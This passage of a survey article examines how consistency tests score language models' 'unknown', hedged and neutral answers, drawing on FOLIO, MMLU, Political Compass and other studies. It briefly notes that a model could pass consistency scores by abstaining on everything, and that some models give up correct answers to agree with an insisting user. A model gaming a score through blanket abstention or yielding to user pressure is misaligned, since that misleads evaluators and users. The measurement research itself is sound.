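Claude's "unknown" was weak evidence that a conclusion was open, since the model gave that label almost as often when the label was wrong as when it was right. GPT-5.2 distinguished open from settled conclusions better, though it still missed many settled ones. The prompt told both models not to use "unknown" to express doubt about their own reasoning. The ban on written reasoning probably made the task harder, and Huang and colleagues caution that the results do not show the best either model can do on FOLIO.

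The researchers also tried to reduce the number of epistemic unknowns by asking about each conclusion and its negation. If the two labels are definite and fit the negation map, their method accepts them. It does not accept a double "unknown" at once, because that pair fits the map whether the premises leave the claim open or the model has simply failed to reach the answer. Consistency cannot distinguish the two cases, so the method looks for more evidence:

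1. The model reconsiders each "unknown". If it keeps the label, it must name the missing premise.
2. If only one side is now definite, the method uses the negation map to work out the other.
3. If both sides are still unknown, the model answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the premises entail the claim, and whether they entail its negation. One "yes" and one "no" settle the label. Any other combination leaves it as "unknown".

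In one puzzle, the premises did not settle whether the Picuris Mountains are in Texas. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered "false" when asked once. Under the full method, it ended with "unknown" for both the claim and its negation. It then answered "no" to both entailment questions, and the method correctly kept "unknown".

The method reduced epistemic unknowns from 41.5% to 36.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 72.6% to 53.3% for Claude. Overall accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude. However, Claude wrongly gave definite labels to 21 of the 69 open conclusions, up from 13, while GPT-5.2 stayed at eight. The method averaged between four and five model calls per conclusion, and the researchers did not test whether majority voting with the same number of calls would have worked as well.

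Epistemic unknowns also appear when models can reason before answering. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose "Unknown" on 15% to 22% of the FOLIO items that had a definite answer. On FLD, a set of artificial proofs, they did so on 39% to 69% of such items.

Without the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the items they had declined, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they could not work out the answer, they could solve only about a third of these items (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). The models could have answered some of the epistemic unknowns, but many probably reflect a failure to find the proof.

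The models' explanations do not help separate these cases. When the researchers asked whether the fault lay with the model or the question, the models answered that it lay with the question for 94.6% to 100% of these abstentions.

### Two demands on entailment

When one claim follows from another, calling a model "consistent" can mean either of two things. The *no-conflict demand* is that the model's commitments can all be true together. The *follow-through demand* is that the model also accepts what follows from them. All iron is metal, so a tester can apply both demands to questions about the same piece of material:

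| "Is it iron?" | "Is it metal?" | No conflict? | Follows through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Don't know | Yes | No |
| Don't know | No | Yes | No |
| Don't know | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a model answers "yes" to iron and "don't know" to metal, its first answer implies that it should have answered "yes" to the second question too. The two answers cannot contradict each other, because only the first makes a claim. The fourth row has the same fault in reverse. If the material is not metal, it cannot be iron, so the model should have answered "no" to the first question.

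The usual implication score imposes only the no-conflict demand. A model that replies "don't know" to every conclusion would pass.

The same distinction explains much of the disagreement over how to score reworded questions. An answer to one wording entails the same answer to the other, so a model that says "yes" to one and "don't know" to the other hasn't contradicted itself, but it has failed to give an answer that its "yes" entails. The compatibility rule requires only that the answers don't conflict, while the own-label rule also requires the model to give the entailed answer. The failure rule also requires the model to have an answer in the first place, which is a test of knowledge rather than consistency.

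Follow-through is usually a fair demand for rewordings, because the model only has to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing. But nobody could meet that demand completely for entailment in general. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved yet, and it isn't irrational to say "I don't know" about one of those.

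The demand is more reasonable when the model holds the premises firmly, the conclusion is only a few steps away, and the tester asks about it directly and leaves room for reasoning. (If the model thinks each premise is only probable, it may also reasonably doubt a conclusion that needs all of them.)

Yu and colleagues built the first of these conditions into their test. They attribute a missed conclusion to a model's reasoning only if the model answers consistently and correctly about each underlying fact across several wordings, and answers each sub-question correctly on its own.

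Three models with nearly equal scores for stable knowledge failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combined two facts, though each figure rests on only 17 to 25 questions. At the benchmark's six-fact level, every model that could be measured failed at least two-thirds of the time. Letting the models reason in writing reduced failures by a factor of three to five. These failures include wrong answers as well as abstentions, so they indicate what the models could infer rather than how often they said "don't know". The models were also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For models like these, it seems fair to expect follow-through over one step with written reasoning, but not over eight steps without it.

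A model can get a question wrong even when it has all the premises in view. The researchers gave one of the models puzzles about invented people and places, with all the facts in the prompt. It answered every sub-question correctly in 36 of the 165 puzzles, but got the combined question wrong in 32 of those 36 (88.9%).

The task also affects what a model can infer. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models tax cases containing contradictory facts, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases declined to calculate the tax in at most 15% of these cases. In 63% to 76%, they gave the answer to the original case, which had no contradiction. When asked only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

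From the tax calculations alone, a reader might have concluded that the models could not detect these conflicts. A tester should therefore ask the model directly whether the premises settle the conclusion before excusing a "don't know" as the result of too hard an inference.

Another approach is to find a model's limits by having it try each question repeatedly. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this in training, with 16 attempts per question. It penalises "I don't know" if at least one attempt is correct and rewards it if none is. A consistency test could likewise excuse a "don't know" only if repeated attempts never reached the conclusion.

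Counting a question as within a model's abilities if the model answers it correctly at least once in 16 attempts would work poorly for yes-or-no questions. A model that guessed at random would succeed with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁶, or more than 99.99%. Almost every question would then seem within the model's abilities, so the tester would need to require more than one correct answer.

### Checking a whole set of answers

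Salla and colleagues apply the no-conflict demand to whole sets of answers. Their benchmark contains 390 case files, each with premises about, for example, a schedule or an access policy. The model answers bundles of about five related queries, labelling each statement "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the negation, and "unknown" adds no commitment. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true, is then run on the premises and commitments together.

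This test catches conflicts that pairwise comparisons would miss. For example, a model's answers might place meeting A before B, B before C, and C before A. Any two of those claims can be true together, but all three cannot. The test is strict, since one conflict makes the whole bundle inconsistent.

Without the solver's help, 56% of the bundles from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, were consistent. In the full method, the solver identified which commitments clashed, and the model revised as few of them as possible. The consistent share rose to 94%, and accuracy on individual queries rose from 80% to 85%. For the other four models in the main comparison, the consistent share started between 46% and 55% and finished between 88% and 92%.

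More frequent abstention could have produced the same improvement. Because "unknown" adds no commitment, a model can remove a conflict by changing one of the clashing answers to "unknown". If it answered "unknown" to every query, all its bundles would be consistent. The repair method itself changes an answer to "unknown" after two failed attempts to fix it.

Salla and colleagues therefore checked whether the models were just giving fewer definite answers. They report that "unknown" made up 17% to 19% of outputs with or without the checks and repairs. The "unknown" labels also became more accurate, which is further evidence that the method did more than encourage abstention.

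One result is hard to reconcile with that stable share. In a simpler version of the method, the solver only checks for conflicts, and a clashing answer becomes "unknown". In a separate set of runs, this version raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent bundles from 62% to 92%, while "unknown" rose only from 18% to 19% of outputs. Changing just one answer to "unknown" in each newly consistent bundle should have raised the share of "unknown" by about six percentage points (30 points ÷ 5.1 answers per bundle). Either a similar number of answers moved from "unknown" to a definite label, or the checks changed the answers in some other way.

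The bundle score also misses cases where the premises settle a query but the model answers "unknown", since the bundle remains consistent. These mistakes appear only in the accuracy score, which is available here because the benchmark supplies a correct label for every query.

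## How should hedged and partial answers be scored?

"Mozart probably visited Prague" commits a model to more than "I don't know" but less than "yes". If a tester records it as "yes", a later "probably not" looks like a complete reversal. If the tester records it as an abstention, a later "no" seems consistent with it. Testers therefore need to record both what the model claims and how strongly it claims it.

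Four forms of reply fall between a plain answer and a non-answer:

| Form | Question | Sample reply | What it commits the model to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded confidence | "Did Mozart ever visit Prague?" | "He probably did." | The visit, but weakly |
| Attribution | "Did Mozart ever visit Prague?" | "Some historians say he did." | A claim about historians |
| Both sides | "Was Homer a single poet?" | "The style suggests one poet, the repetitions several." | Evidence on each side, but no verdict |
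| Coarse answer | "When did the Channel Tunnel open?" | "In the 1990s." | A range that contains the date |

An answer that attributes a view to others should be scored by whether the model adopts that view. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scores a political answer only if the system presents it as its own view, and counts refusals separately. "Some historians say" fails that test, and MASK also treats such wording as non-committal. "Historians agree that he did" is harder to classify because it attributes the view to others, but most readers would take it as an endorsement.

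A reply that presents both sides asserts neither, so a tester can treat it like "don't know" when comparing it with a definite answer. But if it ends "on balance, one poet", it is a graded answer.

### Coarse answers

A model might answer "1994" to one wording of the Channel Tunnel question and "in the 1990s" to another. Both answers are true even though they don't match, so a scorer should check whether both answers can be true together.

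The consistency score for partial answers depends on how the answers are compared. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. Suppose a model answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half. A test that requires each answer to imply the other counts these as a disagreement, because "Hawaii" does not imply "Honolulu", while a test for contradiction does not. With ten replies of each kind, only 90 of the 190 pairs match under the first test, so the consistency score is 0.47, compared with 1.0 under the second.

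When some answers are coarse, testers have to compare every pair of answers instead of sorting them into groups and counting the groups. "In the 1990s" is compatible with both "1994" and "1997", but those two years conflict with each other. Recording how specific each answer is also helps, since "in the twentieth century" is compatible with a hundred different years.

### Graded answers as probabilities

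The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) derives this from two axioms: the probabilities of all possibilities total one, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add.

Suppose "probably" means a probability of at least 0.6. If a model replies "probably" both to "Did Mozart visit Prague?" and to "Is it true that Mozart never visited Prague?", the two probabilities total at least 1.2, so the replies are incoherent even though neither is a flat assertion. Replying "possibly" to both may be coherent, because if "possibly" covers anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the model could assign each a probability of 0.5.

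More generally, suppose the first hedge covers the range from *l*₁ to *u*₁ and the second covers *l*₂ to *u*₂. Replies to a statement and its negation can be coherent only if:

*l*₁ + *l*₂ ≤ 1 ≤ *u*₁ + *u*₂

Hedged answers to rewordings of the same question should have overlapping probability ranges. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The probabilities of mutually exclusive answers must not add up to more than one, so it is incoherent to answer both "probably 1961" and "probably 1962" when asked for one person's birth year. Answering "possibly" for each year could be an honest report of doubt.

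*BeliefScope* (2026) uses a simpler, three-level method. It codes false as 0, uncertain as 1 and true as 2, so coherent answers to a statement and its negation add up to 2. Answering "uncertain" to both therefore passes. Answering "probably" to both also passes if "probably" is coded as uncertain, even though a statement and its negation can't both be probable.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured how close a model's probabilities that a label applies to a text and that it does not apply come to adding up to one. The researchers asked the two questions separately for 480 such pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text, the total differed from one by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, it differed by 0.293 when the researchers calculated the probabilities from the first word of the model's answer, and by 0.122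 when the model wrote them out.

The two methods also gave opposite results for Qwen. With the first-word method, Qwen leaned towards "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs, and "yes" to both in only four. With written probabilities, it leaned towards "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in ten. A coherence score therefore depends on how the tester obtains the probabilities as well as on the model.

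*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) adds that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the probability axioms alone don't require the answers to agree. A disagreement shows that the model's estimates shift between prompts, but it is weaker evidence that the model holds incoherent beliefs at any one moment.

### Turning words into numbers

Hedges have no fixed numerical values. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give probabilities for 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but "possible" averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average includes some people who put "possible" near zero and others who put it near 50%.

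Converting words into average values can make coherent answers look incoherent. In the human data, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%. If a model calls rain "likely" and a day without rain "unlikely", its answers are consistent, but the human averages would put their total 15 percentage points short of 100%.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original number, and Llama 3 8B's were 28 points away. Answering "50" every time would have given an average error of 25, so it makes little sense to convert hedges into numbers for the weakest models.

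Readers also interpret a hedge as a range of confidence rather than a single value. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a model's reply conveyed. The average range was 0.23 wide in English and 0.29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower values to strongly worded replies than the other speakers did, so a conversion table made for English may not work for other languages.

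### How much tolerance to allow

Even numerical answers need some tolerance. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* checked whether pairs of statements satisfied four probability constraints to within 0.00000001. For every model and subject, at most 0.206% of pairs passed.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, argue that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another. They set their threshold at roughly the error of giving 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, a total of 110%. They measure violations by treating the probabilities as betting prices and calculating the profit that a bettor could guarantee. For a statement with probability *p* and a negation with probability *q*, this is:

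violation = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

Probabilities of 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation give a score of about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057, even though both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. A probability of 0.01 for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1 for the statement, while 0.89 implies odds of only about 8 to 1, so the answers in the second pair are much further apart than the 0.1 difference suggests.

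A tester can also measure the noise directly by repeating identical questions. Li and colleagues did this and found that noise alone would make Jev miss by about 0.013, roughly a fifth of its actual miss.

Verbal hedges should be scored more leniently than numerical probabilities. A reasonable rule is to count two hedges as incoherent only if no values within their ranges are compatible, then check whether the result depends on where the ranges begin. For example, answering "probably" to both a claim and its negation is incoherent if "probably" starts at 0.6, but just passes if it starts at 0.5, because both probabilities could be exactly 0.5.

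### The Distributional Correctness Score

Two models can be equally confident in an answer but differ in where they place the rest of their probability. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, gives this example, in which C is correct:

| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

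Accuracy and confidence in the right answer don't distinguish these models. Burns's Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) does. In its basic form it is:

DCS = (*p*(correct) − *p*(wrong)) × (1 − *p*(don't know))

Here *p*(wrong) is the total probability on all wrong answers. Model 1 scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.1881, and Model 2 scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.1159. Scores range from −1 for certainty in wrong answers to +1 for certainty in the right one, and complete abstention scores zero.

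The difference also affects consistency. If a tester drew two answers at random from each model's distribution, Model 1 would give two conflicting definite answers about 65% of the time and Model 2 about 19% of the time. Model 2's rate is lower because it puts probability on "I don't know" that Model 1 puts on wrong answers, so it more often abstains instead of contradicting itself.

Testers can change the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Tripling the penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

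Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero. The best score was 0.19, from a model with 67.8% accuracy on the same questions.

Burns knowingly accepts that DCS is not a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score. Suppose a model thinks A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 40% chance. Reporting those figures would earn 0.2 if A is right and −0.2 if B is, for an expected score of 0.04. Claiming certainty in A would have an expected score of 0.2. Burns wants to reward abstention over confident error, but a tester who wants honest degrees of confidence needs a different score. DCS also requires an answer key, so it cannot replace a consistency score.

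### Do hedges match a model's uncertainty?

A change from "probably" to "possibly" is evidence of a change in confidence only if the model's hedges reflect its confidence. Yona and colleagues tested this by comparing decisiveness with confidence. *Decisiveness* is the probability a reader would assign to a claim from the reply alone. *Confidence* is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. *Faithfulness* is one minus the gap between the two. If a model states "1961" without hedging but half of its other answers give different years, its decisiveness is 1, its confidence is 0.5, and its faithfulness is 0.5.

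With an ordinary prompt, the five GPT and Gemini models never hedged. Their faithfulness, averaged evenly across confidence levels, was 0.52 to 0.57, barely above the 0.5 a model would get by always sounding certain. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but their hedges still tracked their confidence only weakly. Asking them to give less specific answers when unsure did not help.

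In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the models' own sampled answers, with hedges added. The models then expressed their uncertainty more faithfully, without changing how often they gave each answer. Such training would improve a consistency score that accounts for hedges but barely change one that ignores them.

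One objection to Yona and colleagues' method is that it gives hedges the meaning a human reader would, whereas a model might use "perhaps" in its own consistent way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence when using it on one set of questions, then checked whether that average predicted the model's confidence when using it on other sets.

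The predictions were fairly good on similar questions but worse on other tasks. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its different hedges corresponded to very similar levels of confidence, so its choice of hedge conveyed little.

Most models ranked their hedges in roughly the same order across tasks, but much of that agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Distinguishing hedged from unhedged replies therefore seems safer than relying on fine differences between hedges.

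Terranova and colleagues found that models' verbal hedges matched their accuracy on multiple-choice questions better than their stated percentages did, so asking for a percentage isn't clearly better than relying on verbal hedges. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options matched best, but many commercial systems don't reveal these.

### What a middle option means

Opinion tests often offer "neutral" between "agree" and "disagree". Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, cite research that found four reasons why people choose a middle option:

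- they are neutral
- they lack information
- they aren't sure what the statement means
- they think the answer varies with the situation

Wachter and colleagues conclude that a middle option differs from an option not to answer. In their scale for political statements, they left out the middle option and included "prefer not to answer" instead. 92.55% of ChatGPT's replies received that label.

A "neutral" answer can be a real stance or indecision, and the difference matters for scoring, as it does with suspended judgement and ignorance. A later "agree" shows a change of view only if "neutral" was a real stance. Some studies merge these meanings. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) treats "Skip" and "Prefer not to answer" as neutral options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) combines "Equal Preference" and "Depends" into one neutrality rate. This rate ranged from 48.2% to 100% across 24 models when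 they were asked directly about their preferences.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let models settle a choice between patients by flipping a coin. People often chose the coin flip, but models rarely did, regardless of how the researchers described indecision. The tasks and models differed from those in *Mind the Gap*, so comparing the two papers doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but it does give a reason not to treat a single neutrality rate as a general trait of a model.

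The clearest solution is to offer separate options, as *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) does with "indifferent" and "not enough information". When existing data has only one middle label, a tester can calculate the score twice, first treating "neutral" and "agree" as conflicting answers, then as compatible ones. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* uses a similar check for refusals, placing each one at whichever end of the opinion scale would most weaken its finding.

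## Does a model say "don't know" reliably, and what happens when it may not?

A model may abstain on a question once and answer it the next time, or abstain only because the prompt offered the option. Every rule for scoring "don't know" assumes the reply reliably shows that the model can't answer, so testers also need to measure how stable abstention is.

### Does a model abstain on the same questions each time?

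Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested six ways of detecting that a model doesn't know an answer:

| Method | Sign that the model doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The model gives its answer a low probability |
| Stated confidence | The model reports low confidence when asked |
| Internal classifier | A classifier trained on the model's internal activity predicts that it doesn't know |
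| Self-reflection | The model judges its own answer to be wrong |
| More information | The model replies that it needs more information |
| None of the above | The model picks an added "none of the above" option |

A method *rejects* a question if it indicates that the model doesn't know the answer, and *accepts* it otherwise. The researchers applied each method to 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They then altered the prompt by adding extra spaces, introducing small typos, shuffling the answer options, or putting a simple solved example at the start. These changes don't affect what the model knows, so each method should reject the same questions as before.

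Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the sets of questions that a method accepts under two versions of the prompt, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ the sets that it rejects. Zhao and colleagues calculate the overlap separately for each:

accepted overlap = |*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂| ÷ |*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂|

rejected overlap = |*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂| ÷ |*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂|

Each formula divides the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one. The researchers' main measure is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, which is low if either is low. They also report decision agreement, the share of all questions on which the verdict stayed the same.

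Results from the "none of the above" method show why accepted and rejected questions need separate figures. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, adding extra spaces or typos gave an overlap of 0.92 for accepted questions and 0.25 for rejected ones. Shuffling the options gave 0.93 and 0.25. In a set of 1,000 questions, the shuffling results would correspond to about 907 questions accepted both times, 23 rejected both times and 70 that switched.

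| Measure | Calculation | Result | Expected from random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted overlap | 907 ÷ 977 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Rejected overlap | 23 ÷ 93 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Decision agreement | 930 ÷ 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The last column shows the scores expected if the method rejected a random 5.8% of questions each time, which is the average rate implied by these counts. Random rejections would score almost as well on accepted overlap and decision agreement, because the method accepts nearly everything. A decision agreement of 93% is therefore weak evidence of stability. The rejections are clearly not random, but the method repeated only about a quarter of them.

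(Strictly, "none of the above" is a claim that every listed answer is wrong, so it is an imperfect stand-in for "I don't know".)

Overall accuracy at spotting gaps in knowledge can also hide changes in which questions a method rejects. A common measure combines the share of rejections that are justified with the share of real gaps that the method finds. Self-reflection on Mistral scored 0.50 on this measure both before and after the spaces, typos and shuffling. Yet shuffling alone reduced the overlap between the original and new sets of rejected questions to 0.46, so the method was rejecting many different questions with about the same success.

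The total abstention rate is no better a guide to whether a model abstains on the same questions each time. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 abstained on 9.6% (about 39) of 405 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and on 11.4% (about 46) when the questions were reworded. The totals would be the same whether the model had kept all 39 abstentions and added seven or had abstained on 46 entirely different questions.

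A model's answer can also change while the verdict on it stays the same. When Zhao and colleagues added a solved example, the token-probability method's verdicts on Mistral barely changed (combined overlap of 0.97). But Mistral gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions the method accepted both with and without the example.

Agreement between methods was worse. On Mistral, "none of the above" and stated confidence gave the same result on 54% of MMLU questions, but on only 7% of questions from HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Two coin flips would agree half the time. Agreement this low occurs when one method accepts most of what the other rejects. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to very different rejection rates.

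Some of this instability comes from the methods. Several need a cut-off below which a confidence figure counts as "doesn't know", and the standard procedure sometimes set it as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. Replacing such extreme values with 0.5 raised the combined overlap for stated confidence on HellaSwag from 0.05 to 0.48 when the options were shuffled. The researchers say they are testing the methods, not the models, but that distinction is harder to maintain for "none of the above" and "more information", since both rely on the model's reply.

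The "more information" method also shows how easily a prompt can steer such replies. When the prompt included a solved example, the method's combined overlap on Mistral fell to 0.04. In the example, the answer to whether more information was needed was "No", and the researchers suspect that the model copied it.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Within the Llama 3 family, "none of the above" was most stable on a 3-billion-parameter model and less stable on a 70-billion-parameter one. All the models tested are now old, and the study used only multiple-choice questions.

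### What an "unknown" option does

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* reports that adding "Unknown" as an answer option to true/false logic puzzles led three newer models to abstain on an average of 34.5% of the puzzles and lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points.

The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the new word almost as often, at rates within 6.2 points of the originals. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

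The paper concludes that the extra option itself triggers the abstention and that models may be imitating the surface pattern of abstaining. The second conclusion seems too strong. The random words show that the label hardly matters, but a model that reads any spare option as "unknown" could still be using it to express real doubt. The better evidence for imitation is that the models could often answer the same puzzles when they had to.

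The same change had little effect on four-option exam questions, where abstention stayed between 0.2% and 7.4%. The models' error rates don't explain this difference. With no option to abstain, GPT-5.4-nano was right on 61.9% of the artificial proofs in FLD and 50.6% of the questions in LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions from civil-service exams. When it could abstain, it did so on 69.4% of the proofs but only 5.6% of the exam questions, even though it was worse at the exam questions. Relabelling the true/false options with letters changed little, so the options' appearance doesn't explain the gap either. The reason may be that "unknown" is a standard answer in logic puzzles like FLD's but unusual in exams.

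Abstention was fairly stable under one prompt format but changed sharply when the format did, so repeating the prompt would not have exposed the problem. When the researchers reran the puzzles on which the models had abstained, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them, compared with 8.2% expected if each run were independent. Moving the abstention option to a different position changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points.

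The models did choose "Unknown" far more often when it was the right answer, and among instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models, unnecessary abstention fell as size increased. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined free abstention on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, modelling the chance of abstaining as a function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. It concludes that confidence drives behaviour. The two findings are compatible, since confidence could determine which questions a model is most inclined to skip, while the prompt determines how low confidence must be before it skips them.

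*Second Guess* (2026) tests a model's uncertainty by asking it a four-option question, then asking again with "I don't know" added at a random position. If the model's choice changes, even from one definite answer to another, the method records the result as "I don't know". This is a reasonable way to catch unreliable answers, but it would be a poor way to prepare data for a consistency score, because it would turn a contradiction into an abstention, which some scoring rules don't penalise.

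### What the conversation does

Earlier remarks in a conversation can change abstention even more than an extra option. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, November 2026) tested whether models recover from an earlier mistake. The researchers collected questions that each of four open models had answered wrongly from memory, then asked those questions again with the wrong answer in the conversation. The models couldn't search in this part of the study. The researchers gave them the same passages with and without the wrong answer.

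Some passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, so abstaining was often sensible. Presenting the wrong answer as the model's own confident statement ("The answer is …") lowered abstention by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss. When a user insisted on the wrong answer ("I'm certain the answer is … Please confirm it."), abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, but barely changed for Gemma. Nemotron almost never abstained in any condition.

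The individual changes matter for consistency. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when no answer had been suggested. With the confident wrong answer in the conversation, it still abstained on 190 of them, but gave the suggested answer on 160 and a different wrong answer on 31. Under the compatibility rule, none of these 191 changes would count as a failure. (Each condition was run only once per question, so some of the changes may be chance.)

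When the passages did contain the answer, an insisting user also lowered gpt-oss's accuracy, from 94.9% without a suggestion to 82.4%. Of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion, it abstained on 34 and agreed with the user on 19 when the user insisted.

Pagadala and colleagues point out that the 41-point rise should be read with some caution. The insisting message asked for confirmation, and a reply such as "I can't confirm that" counted as an abstention. Such a reply may answer the request more than the original question, much like the premise rejections that Aamir and Bin Adil had to separate from real withdrawals. The message also changed the speaker and the wording, so the study can't show which change mattered.

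### The case against forcing an answer

Many testers avoid unstable abstention by not letting the model abstain. This is especially common in studies of political opinions and values, where a model may usually reply that it has no opinion.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined this practice using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral choice. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

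In January 2024, the researchers gave the test to ten models without such a prompt. A reply was valid only if it chose one of the four options. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid replies, and the fourth gave one. The three Llama 2 models gave valid replies to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements. The highest rate among the ten models was 75.8%, from a version of Mistral 7B.

The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. It refused outright to answer in only six. It argued both sides in 63 and one side in 22. The one-sided replies are hard to classify under any coding scheme, since the model can disclaim an opinion and still argue for one.

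Pressing the models to answer worked on some but not others. The prompts ranged from "Only answer with the label" to warnings that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still gave few or no valid replies, while at least 80.6% of GPT-3.5's replies were valid. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but not prompts that threatened bad consequences. The share of valid replies in a forced-choice study therefore depends on both the model and how the prompt forces a choice.

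The forced answers were also unstable. Across ten near-identical wordings of the request, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral with 14. When the researchers instead asked for a short text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post, the majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed in the other direction. Random instability would have produced changes both ways, so probably either the forced-answer format pushed answers towards agreement or the short-text format pushed them towards disagreement.

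Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks under pressure is poor evidence about the model. They prefer open-ended tests that resemble real use, and claims limited to the setting tested. Their own open-ended test was still partly constrained because it told the model to take a clear stance.

### The case for forcing an answer

Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable view later in 2024. They defended the assumption that a forced choice captures some of a model's general behaviour, and noted that social scientists learn from surveys even though people are inconsistent too. They used roughly 8,000 questions, including translations, and focused on GPT-4o and open models with at least 34 billion parameters.

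These models were fairly consistent across rewordings, and about as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 0.46, where higher means less consistent, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 across related questions on the same topic, and people averaged 0.29. The comparison probably favors the models, because people had to answer yes or no, while the researchers could record small shifts in a model's probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that this may overstate human inconsistency.

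Testers often read a forced-choice answer by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the option letters "A" and "B". One objection is that the model may be far more likely to begin "As an AI, I cannot…", in which case it would almost never reply with either letter. Moore and colleagues checked for this and found that the models put most of their probability on the option letters, whether or not one of the options was to abstain.

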